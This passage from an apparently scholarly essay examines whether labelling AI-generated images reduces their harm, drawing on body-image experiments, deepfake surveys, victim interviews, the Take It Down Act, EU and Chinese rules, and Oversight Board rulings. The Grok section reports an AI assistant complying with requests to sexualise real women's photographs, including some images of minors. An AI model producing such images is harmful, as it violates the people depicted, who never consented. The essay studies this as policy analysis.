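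*Reducing the negative effects of media exposure on body image* (2016), one of the larger experiments, tested disclaimers on pictures of swimsuit models and critical commentary written over the advertisement with 1,268 women. Neither made women more satisfied with their bodies. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a meta-analysis of such experiments, describes their findings as divergent. Still, The Conversation's *This image has been digitally altered* reports that in many experiments women's body image dropped by the same amount with or without a label.

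The labels made things worse for some women. Women who were already very unhappy with their bodies became more so after seeing certain disclaimers, including warnings that the picture might be bad for their health or body image. Disclaimers that listed the edited body parts also did harm, perhaps because they drew attention to those parts. Women who already restricted their eating ate fewer calories after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing the same picture without the label. This is one of the few findings on disclosure about what people did rather than what they said they would do.

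Telling a woman that a picture is retouched probably fails to help because her dissatisfaction comes from comparing herself with it, which doesn't require believing it is real. The information corrects her beliefs about the model, but she can know that no one has legs like that and still feel worse about her own. Media-literacy lessons in schools have done a little better, according to *Altered Images*, though the effects were small and didn't always last.

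When a label says that a photo of a model has been retouched, viewers still know that she exists and may assume that she looks nearly as good in person. A label saying that the person doesn't exist might do more to discourage viewers from comparing themselves with the image. But in Alvero and colleagues' hiring experiment, the generated faces were so attractive that they lowered people's ratings of real candidates, so a standard that nobody meets can still affect how people judge others.

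### Images with no claim to correct

Researchers have mostly tested labels on images that convey a specific claim, such as that Carter took a bribe, Whittaker drove the car, or Biden became a Buddhist. Viewers can judge each of these claims false, and a label gives them a reason to. A generated picture of children in a filthy street, captioned "Ghana", conveys no claim that specific. A viewer who learns that AI made it can conclude that the street doesn't exist and still think that Ghana looks like this. The viewer may even become more confident of it, assuming that the generator averaged thousands of real photographs.

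The experiments on belief probably overstate how much a label would reduce the effect of stereotyped imagery. The body-image research seems a better guide, because those pictures also influence viewers through repetition and by setting a standard, and disclosure mostly failed to reduce their effect. But women compare themselves with models, whereas donors looking at a refugee are forming an idea of somebody else, so a label might reduce one effect and not the other.

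These experiments also don't show how people would respond to a labelled picture of suffering. Bünzli and Eppler's pictures showed ruined cities, and the laboratory faces were smiling, neutral or angry, so none of them is much like the woman outside the tent. Donors might feel as much pity for an invented refugee as for a real one, as with the floods. Or they might withhold it, as with the smiles, because there is no real person in the picture to help.

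Humiliation is harder still to study this way. Participants in these experiments watched alone, and nobody they knew had seen the same video. A teenager in a sexual deepfake suffers partly because everyone at school has seen it and she knows they have. Measuring each viewer's opinion separately misses this, so the finding that a politician's reputation recovered within a week is weak evidence of how long her humiliation would last. Researchers also can't ethically show participants a sexual deepfake of a real person made without that person's consent, and one made with consent is a different kind of image.

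The stereotype question is much easier to test. Researchers could repeat AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, but tell a random half of the participants that the pictures are photographs and the other half that AI made them. They could then ask everyone again a week later, and give them a small sum to donate or keep, to see whether the label affects more than their first guess. Glickman and Sharot's experiment doesn't show whether a label matters, because everyone who saw its pictures of financial managers knew that they came from an AI.

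## Does disclosure make an image less wrong to the public or to the person shown?

Warnings make people less likely to believe a fake video, but those who know it is fake may still think its maker did something terrible to the person in it. Surveys can test this by asking people to judge fakes with and without a label.

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Respondents thought sexual deepfakes made without consent were extremely harmful, and they overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong, but labelling non-sexual deepfakes made them seem substantially less wrong. Non-sexual deepfakes also seemed less wrong if the act they showed was not defamatory in itself, such as a neighbour washing a car rather than using illegal drugs.

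In a follow-up study, respondents judged making and spreading a sexual deepfake to be as harmful as spreading genuine intimate images without consent ("revenge porn"), and slightly more blameworthy.

So for non-sexual fakes, the public seems to accept something like the deception argument, that the wrong is a false and damaging claim about somebody, which a label corrects. If the appeal carried a label, the woman in the refugee camp whose face a generator happened to reproduce could also show the label to neighbours who accuse her of selling her picture. For sexual fakes, respondents must be objecting to something that a label doesn't remove.

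### Why the label might not count

The obvious explanation is that the person shown never consented, which is still true after the maker admits the video is fake. Benn's and Kirkpatrick's theories both predict this result, but two more ordinary explanations would also account for it.

Someone who cares only about whether people believe a sexual video is real could see little value in labeling it, because labels can be removed. The faked picture of film crews in Gaza lost its honest label within two days, and a sexual video would probably lose one faster. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people about a notice that nobody can remove.

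The other is a limit of rating scales. If people already give the labelled video nearly the worst possible rating, they have little room to rate an unlabelled one worse. Asking them directly which is worse would avoid this.

### Are genuine images worse?

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 2.2% figure for victims of sexual deepfakes, differs from Kugler and Pace on how fakes compare with genuine images. Its 2023 survey asked 16,693 adults in ten countries to rate whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). They rated sharing genuine images without consent 0.27 points higher than sharing sexual deepfakes of ordinary people, and filming or photographing somebody without consent 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of them.

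The larger gap is a poor measure of how much origin matters, because secretly filming someone also involves spying on them. The gap for sharing is a better measure, and it fits the view that only a genuine image exposes private facts.

The two surveys also asked different questions. Someone might think a deepfake does as much harm as a leaked photograph but be less sure that the police should deal with it. Only 28.1% of the people surveyed in the ten countries knew even a little about sexual deepfakes beforehand, so many were judging something they had only just read about.

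Neither survey suggests that most people consider "it's only a fake" much of an excuse. Umbach and colleagues asked how strongly respondents agreed that people shouldn't get upset when someone makes a deepfake of them without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the median answer was 1 in every country.

More recent British figures look less reassuring. CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non-consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that 25% of about 1,700 people in a survey commissioned for the police found such deepfakes acceptable or were neutral. That figure doesn't separate people who approve from people who are neutral, and it can't be used to measure a change in opinion because the earlier surveys asked different questions.

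### Imagining yourself in the video

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that a partner or a stranger had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. Each read three scenarios, in which the video showed them performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. The maker wanted to harm them, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure. Respondents then rated how acceptable it would be to make the video, share it or seek it out.

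In the median scenario, 90% found making the video unacceptable and about 94% found sharing it unacceptable, but only 53% objected to someone seeking it out. Responses depended heavily on what the video showed. In the sexual scenario that people minded least, a partner made the video for sexual pleasure, and 82% found that unacceptable. Only 32% objected to a partner making a video of them playing a sport for entertainment.

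Respondents had to assume that they did not know the video existed, so their answers about making it come close to judgments of Öhman's secret deepfake. Kirkpatrick thinks intuitions about that case are deadlocked, but these answers lean heavily towards calling it wrong. They don't settle the matter, because the scenario didn't guarantee that the video would stay secret. One respondent accepted a sexual video made by a partner, provided it was not shared. Another raised roughly Öhman's puzzle, disliking the idea of a stranger making one but comparing it to a fantasy, a written story or a drawing, none of which the respondent could prevent.

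People most often objected to the lack of consent. Some wrote about their bodies, including one who said "my body and how it looks belongs to me". Others found the idea creepy or gross, especially if the maker was a stranger or had a strange motive. The maker's motive affected ratings of even innocent videos. When the maker meant harm, the odds of a more favourable rating were about 49 times as high for a sporting video as for a sexual one. When the maker wanted sexual pleasure, they were only about 4 times as high. A label saying that the match never took place would not address an objection to the maker's motive.

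People judged viewers noticeably less harshly. Respondents in the ten-country survey likewise thought that viewing sexual deepfakes deserved criminal penalties less than making or sharing them. The public seems to blame mostly the people who make or share the images. If people are troubled by strangers looking at them, it is a little odd that they blame viewers less.

### What depicted people describe

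Finding a deepfake of yourself is different from imagining one. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen had experienced sexual deepfake abuse, which included threats to make or share images, and ten had committed it. An earlier paper, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, appears to use the same interviews, so it isn't separate evidence.

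Much of what the fifteen described matches research on genuine images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) lists anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and damage to reputation and finances among the effects that earlier studies found. Poppy (all names are pseudonyms) felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Stella drank heavily and blamed herself. Kim gave up social media and became anxious about being in a room with people. Ashanti worried that an employer might find the picture in twenty years.

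Other harms came from people believing the fakes were real. Somebody put sexual deepfakes of Taylor on a fake account on a subscription site, and one of her managers followed it. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her "side hustle". Ashanti feared that men who thought such pictures were real would assume she was sexually available and pursue her.

Flynn and colleagues think the most distinctive harm is having to prove that the pictures are fake. Someone whose genuine pictures leak doesn't have this problem. The man who sent Stella the images insisted that they showed her and told her that nobody else would know either way. She dreaded having to explain this to a male police officer, and asked, "How do I prove that's not me?"

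The middle column below follows Flynn and colleagues' comparison with research on genuine images. The last column is an inference from what participants described.

| Harm | Also found with genuine images? | Must others believe the fake? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling violated, ashamed or betrayed | Yes | No |
| Not knowing who has a copy or whether it will resurface | Yes | No |
| Withdrawing from friends, dating or social media | Yes | No |
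| Embarrassment before family or neighbours | Yes | Not always |
| Fear of losing work | Yes | Mostly |
| Unwanted sexual approaches from people who saw the images | Yes | Mostly |
| Having to prove that the image is fake | No | They must at least be unsure |

A permanent, honest label would help most with the harms at the bottom of the table. It would have corrected Taylor's manager and spared Stella much of the argument about whether the pictures showed her. Kim still would not have known who had a copy, and Poppy would have felt just as betrayed. The man who sent Stella the pictures was relying on the confusion, so he would not have labeled them.

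Some harms to reputation remain even when people know an image is fake. Participants in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) described a society in which people blame and punish a woman for a deepfake they know is fake. Many thought legal action was out of reach or risky and silence was safer. Where a family's standing suffers if people talk about its daughters, a label may change what people say without stopping the talk.

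McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) object to the word "deepfake" partly because it suggests a sharp division between real and fake, while the images feel very real to the women concerned. They also call the images a "record of abuse". A deepfake is a record in a different sense from the photographs in *Ferber*, because it is evidence of what its maker did to the woman whose face he used, not of the events it shows.

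X may offer a cleaner test of the harms that don't depend on viewers believing an image is real. Users there have publicly asked the platform's AI assistant, Grok, for sexualised pictures of particular women, and anyone who reads such a request above the picture knows that Grok made it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), which analyses these requests, classes non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery as a form of sexual abuse. Interviews with the women shown, compared with the interviews in Australia, could show how much distress remains when almost nobody believes the pictures are real.

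Some people who make deepfakes think nobody suffers if everyone who sees the image knows it is fake. One man interviewed by Flynn and colleagues remembered thinking that "no one's going to get hurt", and another had assumed the pictures would never reach the woman shown. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports similar attitudes in a newer survey by Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Friends who share a deepfake as a joke have usually told one another that it is fake, but they haven't asked the woman for her consent.

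Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common each one is. People whom a deepfake barely troubled may also be less likely to volunteer, which could make the typical effect look worse than it is. People who never found out about a deepfake of themselves can't volunteer, so the interviews leave out the case on which philosophers disagree most.

### How much these judgments prove

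Even if nearly everyone thinks a labelled sexual deepfake is wrong, their agreement is a poor guide to whether it is. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A large majority may have recognised a wrong, but it may also share a taboo or be mistaken about the facts.

In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told people in Brazil and the United States about a family who ate their pet dog after a car killed it. Many participants called this wrong although they agreed that it harmed no one. Perhaps labelled deepfakes provoke the same reaction to a broken taboo, and people cite the lack of consent to justify their disgust.

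Brigham and colleagues have some evidence against taboo as the full explanation. Among respondents whose scenario involved a partner making a sexual deepfake, 116 of 154 thought it totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate images together by consent, but none thought it totally acceptable for a partner to make a synthetic one without consent. So most of these people had no general objection to sexual images. Taboo may still explain part of the result, because respondents who disapproved of the consensual images were also harsher on non-consensual AI videos of every kind, including the sporting ones.

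A few respondents called the videos a violation of privacy, but they may have been mistaken about the facts. If Koplin and Bhatia are right that an AI system reveals nothing about the real body, that objection doesn't apply to most sexual deepfakes. Lack of consent is a better reason, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Nobody in the scenarios had consented to the sporting videos, yet most respondents accepted one from a partner who meant to entertain. Respondents must think that consent matters more for some subjects, which is a coherent view, though few of them stated it.

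The judgments are least reliable on how serious the wrong is. In an experiment in the United States, Britain and Australia, Eaton et al. (2025) tested whether the victim's gender and race affected how much harm people saw. American participants thought that making a sexual deepfake harmed a Black woman less than a white or Asian woman. People also thought that male victims suffered less than female ones. Perhaps men do suffer less on average, since a sexual picture tends to do a woman more social harm, but nothing similar justifies the result about race. In the ten-country survey, more men (1.6%) than women (0.7%) said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them.

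The basic judgment still has value despite these biases, just as a witness who misjudges a car's speed may still be right that it hit someone. But the biases are a good reason not to set penalties by asking the public how bad each case feels.

The distress of the person shown is different because it is a result of the deepfake as well as evidence about it. Even someone who dismisses most people's moral opinions as superstition has to count Kim's fear of a room full of people as a harm.

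But suppose Poppy is upset only because she believes the maker wronged her. Then her distress can't be what made his act wrong, because she would have nothing to be upset about unless it was already wrong. Someone who denies that she was wronged could say that she is mistaken and that the kindest thing would be to correct her.

That reply works for only part of the distress. Taylor's worry about her career and Ashanti's fear of being pursued are about what other people might do, whatever philosophers conclude. These harms are enough to condemn most sexual deepfakes that circulate, without any theory of harmless wrongs. The theories add an explanation of why Poppy is right to be angry as well as afraid.

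Distress alone can't decide every case. A minister may lose sleep over satire, and that harm is real, but it doesn't rule out the satire, because people in power have to put up with criticism. No one's job requires them to accept appearing in strangers' sexual videos. The respondents in Kugler and Pace make roughly this distinction when they let a label excuse some fakes and not others.

Kugler and Pace use their results to argue that American courts should treat bans on sexual deepfakes like bans on revenge porn, and leave other deepfakes mostly to defamation law. Surveys alone would be weak support, because the public could be wrong about how similar the harms are. The Australian interviews strengthen the argument, because victims described mostly the same injuries.

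The secret deepfake remains the hardest case, because the woman in it feels no distress. Other people, though, worry that they may be in one. A Danish woman in the ten-country survey said it was hard not to wonder whether you had "become a victim yourself without knowing it". Her worry doesn't show that any particular secret file wrongs the person in it, but it is still a burden of living among people who make such images. A label can't reduce it, because she is worried about pictures that nobody will ever show her.

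## How do current laws and platform rules use an image's origin?

Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England to make a sexual deepfake of a woman without her consent, even if the maker never shows it to anybody. The offence covers creating a "purported intimate image" or asking somebody else to create one. It applies only to fakes, meaning images that look like a photograph or film of her but aren't. Parliament has therefore outlawed roughly what the man in Öhman's example did.

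Most rules use origin differently. Some ignore it, others require a disclosure label, and a few go easier on synthetic images than on photographs.

| What the rule does with origin | Example in force |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | English law on sharing intimate images without consent, which covers a picture that "shows, or appears to show" the person |
| Forbids something because it is synthetic | The English offence of creating a purported intimate image |
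| Requires a label | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act; China's labelling measures |
| Treats synthetic images more leniently | The lower US maximum sentence for threatening to publish a sexual deepfake |

American law on child sexual abuse material also belongs in the last row, because it protects some images of fictional children.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of somebody online without their consent, or to threaten to. The Act covers both genuine pictures and "digital forgeries", its term for sexual deepfakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. Publishing either kind of image of an adult carries up to two years in prison.

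The two crimes have slightly different definitions. For a genuine picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that someone took or obtained it in circumstances where the person shown could reasonably expect privacy. For a forgery, they must instead show that the person shown did not consent to its publication. If Koplin and Bhatia are right that a fake reveals nothing private, this difference makes sense, because a privacy test might exclude every deepfake. In both cases prosecutors must also show that the publisher caused harm or meant to, so the Act does not cover a deepfake that its maker never shares.

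The maximum prison sentence for threatening to publish an intimate image of an adult is two years if the image is genuine and 18 months if it is forged. This difference is hard to defend, because a woman who expects her employer to believe a fake has as much reason to pay a blackmailer as she would if the picture were real. She may also have to prove that it is fake.

The Act's test of realism excludes obvious cartoons. It is less clear whether the Act covers a realistic picture with "FAKE" printed across it, since a reasonable person would no longer mistake it for a photograph. Kugler and Pace's respondents thought labelling a sexual deepfake did not make it less wrong, so most people would probably dislike an exception for labelled ones.

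The part of the Act that matters most to platforms applies to both real and AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That person has to identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it appeared without their consent, but doesn't have to say whether it is real. This would have helped Stella, the Australian woman who dreaded having to prove that the pictures of her were fake.

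The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek fines. Civil liberties groups object that the Act protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith but sets no penalty for false requests, so cautious companies will delete whatever anyone complains about. The counterargument is that a platform can restore a lawful picture, but nobody can recall an abusive one after thousands of people have copied it.

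Some evidence suggests that a legal duty changes what platforms do. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* describes a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual content and saw none of it removed within three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals. American law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints. The evidence on people who make the images is less encouraging. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which looked at three forums where users generate such images and found that a new US regulation had not suppressed the activity.

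In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) reviewed 63 state laws. Several states make it a crime to create AI-generated intimate images but don't clearly define who counts as the creator, which could be the person who typed the request, the company that runs the app or the developer who trained the model.

### Bans on undressing tools

A "nudification" app takes an ordinary photograph of a clothed person and produces a fake nude. According to Ding and colleagues, anyone can upload a yearbook photo and get the result within minutes. Earlier laws mostly punished users, but lawmakers have begun to target the tools.

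In 2026 the EU agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. Meta set up the Board in 2020 to review its decisions about content. A ban like this has to depend on synthetic origin, because these systems do something that no camera can do.

It is hard to decide which tools a ban should cover. A ban on apps sold for undressing people would miss general systems, and Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people have used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in photographs into bikinis. A ban on any system able to do this would cover nearly every capable image editor without safeguards. They also argue that the app is only one target, and count eleven kinds of technology that support the trade, including training datasets, app stores, search engines and payment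 processors. An app that cannot take payments or appear in an app store is a much smaller problem, and rules for app stores and payment processors need not mention AI.

### Labelling rules in Europe, China and New York

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it since 2 August 2026. They must do so by the time viewers first see the image. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms. The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than usual, as AI-generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear to be authentic.

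The disclosure duty in Article 50 does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private user who posts a fake of a neighbour usually doesn't have to disclose it. When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the maker still has to disclose it but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, depend much more on how somebody made the content than on what it resembles. Companies that offer AI generation have to add a visible label to content such as generated pictures and a hidden one to the file's data. Platforms then check that data when somebody uploads a file:

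- If the hidden label is there, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If it is missing but the user says that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither but the platform finds traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected.

The measures also forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the company has to explain the user's labelling duty and keep a record for at least six months. Using three grades is more honest than using a single label, because the platform may not know an image's origin. A "suspected" label could still do a lot of damage to someone like Saeed Ismail, whose real photograph strangers took for a fake.

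New York has a narrower rule for advertising. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose "synthetic performers", generated figures that look like human performers but are not recognisable as any real one. The law therefore requires a label only when there is no real person whose consent the advertiser could have sought.

None of the three laws forbids the picture in the unlabelled refugee appeal, but they differ on whether the charity must disclose that it is AI-generated. In China the charity would need a label. In the EU it would depend on what the picture resembles. The woman is not an existing person, but if the caption names a real camp, the picture is presented as showing an existing place, and the charity would probably have to disclose. In New York the woman fits the definition of a synthetic performer almost exactly, but the law covers advertisements for goods and services,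 so it probably doesn't apply to a request for donations.

### When AI generation counts as evidence of missing consent

Platforms remove far more images than courts consider. The Oversight Board has published its reasoning about several of Meta's decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations.

In 2024 the Oversight Board considered two explicit AI images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. Meta had already removed the American image. A user had reported the Indian one, but Meta's system closed the report automatically when nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. In *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, the Board found that both posts broke Meta's rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop". It rejected labels as a remedy because the harm comes from people sharing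 and viewing the images, not only from believing they are real.

The Board also recommended that Meta treat signs of AI generation as a signal that the person shown had not consented. Meta removes intimate images when something indicates a lack of consent, such as a vengeful caption, a news report or a complaint from the person shown. News reports rarely help anyone except celebrities. An adult might have wanted to post a genuine intimate photograph of themselves, and moderators often can't tell whether that is the case. A real woman is much less likely to have agreed to a fake one, so an image's origin is useful evidence about consent.

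Meta took up only part of this. In October 2025 it extended its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery to AI-generated pictures, but still required a separate sign that consent was missing. A case the Board decided in June 2026 shows the result. An Instagram user had posted a sexualised video, apparently AI-generated, and someone reported that it impersonated their friend, who had closed her account and did not report it herself. Meta told the Board that it had no indication she was "a real person", and left the video up for adults. It also said it would have removed the video if she had complained.

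The Board ordered the video's removal and held that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". Meta had treated the lack of a complaint as a sign that there was no victim. Nobody would conclude that about a photograph, because somebody must have stood in front of the camera. So Meta's rule protected people in fakes less than people in photographs, even though the same wording covered both.

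The Board treats AI origin as evidence that a sexual image lacks consent only if there is also some reason to think the person shown exists. If a user discloses that AI made the picture and nothing suggests that it shows a real person, Meta may conclude that it doesn't. The Board accepts that Meta would sometimes remove a picture made with the person's agreement. Meta worries about reports from friends and strangers, because it can't verify that they speak for the person shown and they might target consenting adults. The Board's answer was to let people name trusted accounts in advance.

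### The Scottish councillor

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a deepfake with no sexual content. According to its *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a Facebook user posted the video, which shows a Labour councillor in Scotland, in November 2025. In it she appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women, because white people do that too. The video looked realistic, except that the sound did not quite match her face. It was in an album with a photograph of her and other women at a protest against the far right, and the video and photograph together drew more than 5,000 views.

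The councillor and one other person reported the video, and both appealed when it stayed up. No human at Meta reviewed it until the other person appealed to the Board. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) reports that the councillor told the Board the words went against everything she stood for and that she had gone to the police.

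Meta defended its decision under each of its rules. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) says that its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" does not protect adult public figures, that the statement concerned only some refugees, and that the video seemed to be a joke. Meta also thought the video did not need an AI label.

The Board disagreed with Meta and also with itself:

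| Meta's rule | Majority | Minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | Remove the video, because it accuses refugees as a group of sexual crime | Not hate speech, because it attacks the politician's supposed views, and political speech deserves more protection |
| Misinformation | Not enough for removal, but Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label | One minority wanted only the milder "AI Info" label; another would have removed the video |

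The Board also found that the bullying rule did not require removal, since an elected official gets less protection than a private person.

The majority therefore ordered the video's removal because of what it said about refugees, not because it was fabricated. The councillor benefited only because the invented words insulted somebody else. The album's caption also accused her of tax evasion, without evidence. If the deepfake had shown her confessing to that, the majority would probably have left it up with a label, given its reasoning on misinformation. Yet in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, people who had been warned that an official's confession was fake were still more inclined to think him guilty.

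The dissent on hate speech has some merit. If the councillor had really said those words, a critic could have posted the recording to expose her, and few people would call that post an attack on refugees. The minority read the fake in much the same way, as an attack on her. But she never said the words, so the accusation against refugees comes from whoever made the video. Satirists do invent absurd quotes for politicians, though, and a viewer who saw the joke might think it was aimed only at her. So even the argument about hate speech depends partly on whether viewers would have thought the video was real.

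Meta reserves its strongest label for realistic AI content that is especially likely to seriously mislead people about an important public issue. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta argued against using it on the post because no election or crisis was imminent and few people had engaged with the post. The majority was not convinced, and Meta itself has explained that critical events are not the only factor in the test. Immigration was clearly a matter of public importance in Britain in late 2025.

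The minority that wanted removal argued partly that Meta applies few AI labels, something the Board had already criticised. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* summarises an earlier case in which the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave a video from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran without a High Risk label. In the Instagram case, Meta said it had not been detecting provenance records in videos at scale, and the user had not disclosed the use of AI. Labels that depend on uploaders' honesty will mostly miss people who intend to deceive.

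The Board made nine recommendations in the councillor's case. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) lists several, including wider use of the High Risk label, tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly share misleading AI content, and lower placement in feeds for anything with that label. Under the last recommendation, the label would limit how many people see a post instead of only informing them. That helps explain why one minority thought the label too restrictive for political speech. Meta had 60 days to respond, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

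### The Muslim campaigner

The Board's other ruling that day concerned altered footage of a news interview with a young Muslim woman who volunteered for a women's health campaign. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the video shows her announcing an official health role, exercising and giving advice about healthy eating while consuming junk food. She had said none of this, and the interview was about other health matters. The video was one of many AI-manipulated pictures and videos mocking her, some of which had tens of millions of views.

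Meta left the video up. Its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private adults, but Meta said the ban does not cover fabricating what a person did or said. Most people would expect a rule with that name to cover this. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video under the policy on bullying and harassment, and Kitson reports that it also told Meta to widen the definition to include deepfakes that attribute false words or actions to private individuals.

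The two rulings give a private person more protection than a politician, but neither woman won simply because the video was fake. The campaigner's case was about mockery. Labelling the video as fake would hardly have reduced the mockery, because viewers could laugh at her without believing that she ate junk food on camera.

### Grok and the limits of removal

In December 2025, xAI gave its AI assistant Grok new image-editing abilities on X. Users replied to women's photographs with requests to undress or sexualise them, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated millions of sexualised images in the following weeks, including some of minors.

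Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks to its users and removed illegal content quickly. Two weeks later the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, 61 data protection and privacy authorities jointly warned about image generation inside social media.

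The British and European investigations are based on duties that apply to photographs as well as fakes. They examine whether a company prepared for foreseeable harm, so regulators don't have to assess each image. But the duties Ofcom enforces mainly cover content that users share with one another, and Ofcom said this prevented it from investigating the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

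X first allowed only paying users to generate images in replies. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* collected public conversations with Grok from 19 February, more than a month later, until 27 March. In 1,526 (3.05%) of the 50,041 conversations with a retrievable Grok-generated image, it confirmed that a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person shown lowers the figure to 2.94%. The confirmed cases appeared throughout the period, so X's restriction had not stopped them.

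The researchers sampled only public threads, so these figures do not show how many such pictures Grok made in total. They could not establish whether anyone had consented, and only one person checked the cases that their software flagged. About four in five of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers classed 22.7% as private individuals, but that share is rough because their software identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

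Users often asked for something short of nudity. They requested more revealing clothing in 60.4% of cases and the removal of clothes or more nudity in 42.2%, and many requested both. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover a fake image of a colleague in a bikini. A label required by Article 50 wouldn't tell readers anything new, since anyone reading the thread can see that Grok made the picture.

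Even where the Act applies, the 48-hour deadline starts only when the person shown complains, and by then Grok has already published the picture to everyone in the thread. Someone who asks for another gets it in seconds, and the person shown has to find that one too.

Grok's cases were also concentrated among a small group of users. The requests in the 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 people, and the 170 who made more than one accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20.3%, which X could have prevented by suspending their accounts in time.

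## What can an origin test do in a content rule, and where does it fail?

A rule that depends on whether AI made an image uses origin as a proxy, a fact that is easier to check than the thing the rule-maker cares about. A minimum voting age is also a proxy, because legislators want voters to be mature enough to choose and age is easier to verify than maturity. The voting age is tolerable because age and maturity usually go together and almost everybody can prove their age. Origin has to meet the same two conditions, and how well it does varies with the kind of harm.

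### What origin can stand in for

An image's origin is the best guide to whether making it harmed someone. If police know that AI generated an entire picture, they can stop looking for a victim. This inference fails when a picture is only partly synthetic. If an abuser uses AI to replace the bedroom behind a child in a real photograph, there is still a real victim. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect most media to become a mixture of recorded and generated material, so this problem will grow.

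Origin also bears on deception, but when a picture mixes real and AI-generated content, either label can mislead. In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. According to Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, somebody used AI to sharpen a grainy frame from a genuine video of the shooting, and some social media users then mistook the phone in his hand for a weapon. Labeling the picture as AI might have led people to doubt that the shooting happened, while labeling it as real would have supported the false belief that he was holding a weapon.

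Whether an image is real or AI-generated is a poor guide to how much it influences viewers. Even if generators flood an audience with stereotyped pictures, a moderator looking at one of them can't see the rest.

A picture that presents a group, such as refugees, as helpless does so whether it is real or AI-generated. When a picture shows a recognisable person, though, AI origin is evidence that the person didn't agree to it. The evidence is strongest for sexual images and weaker for ordinary ones, because plenty of people generate portraits of themselves or put a willing friend on a birthday card. But a fake can be dangerous without nudity. Experts told the Oversight Board that in some conservative communities a fake video of a fully clothed woman in public with men can lead to forced marriage or violence.

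Knowing an image's origin can't establish that the person in it exists, though. The Board considered tools that would compare uploads with the faces of people who had signed up for protection, but rejected them because they rely on facial recognition, with its risks of surveillance and bias.

### How platforms find out where an image came from

The simplest way to find out whether an image is AI-generated is to ask whoever uploads it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. Uploaders had supplied roughly 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had added the label. Instagram requires people to declare realistic AI video and audio but not still images, and X doesn't require a declaration at all.

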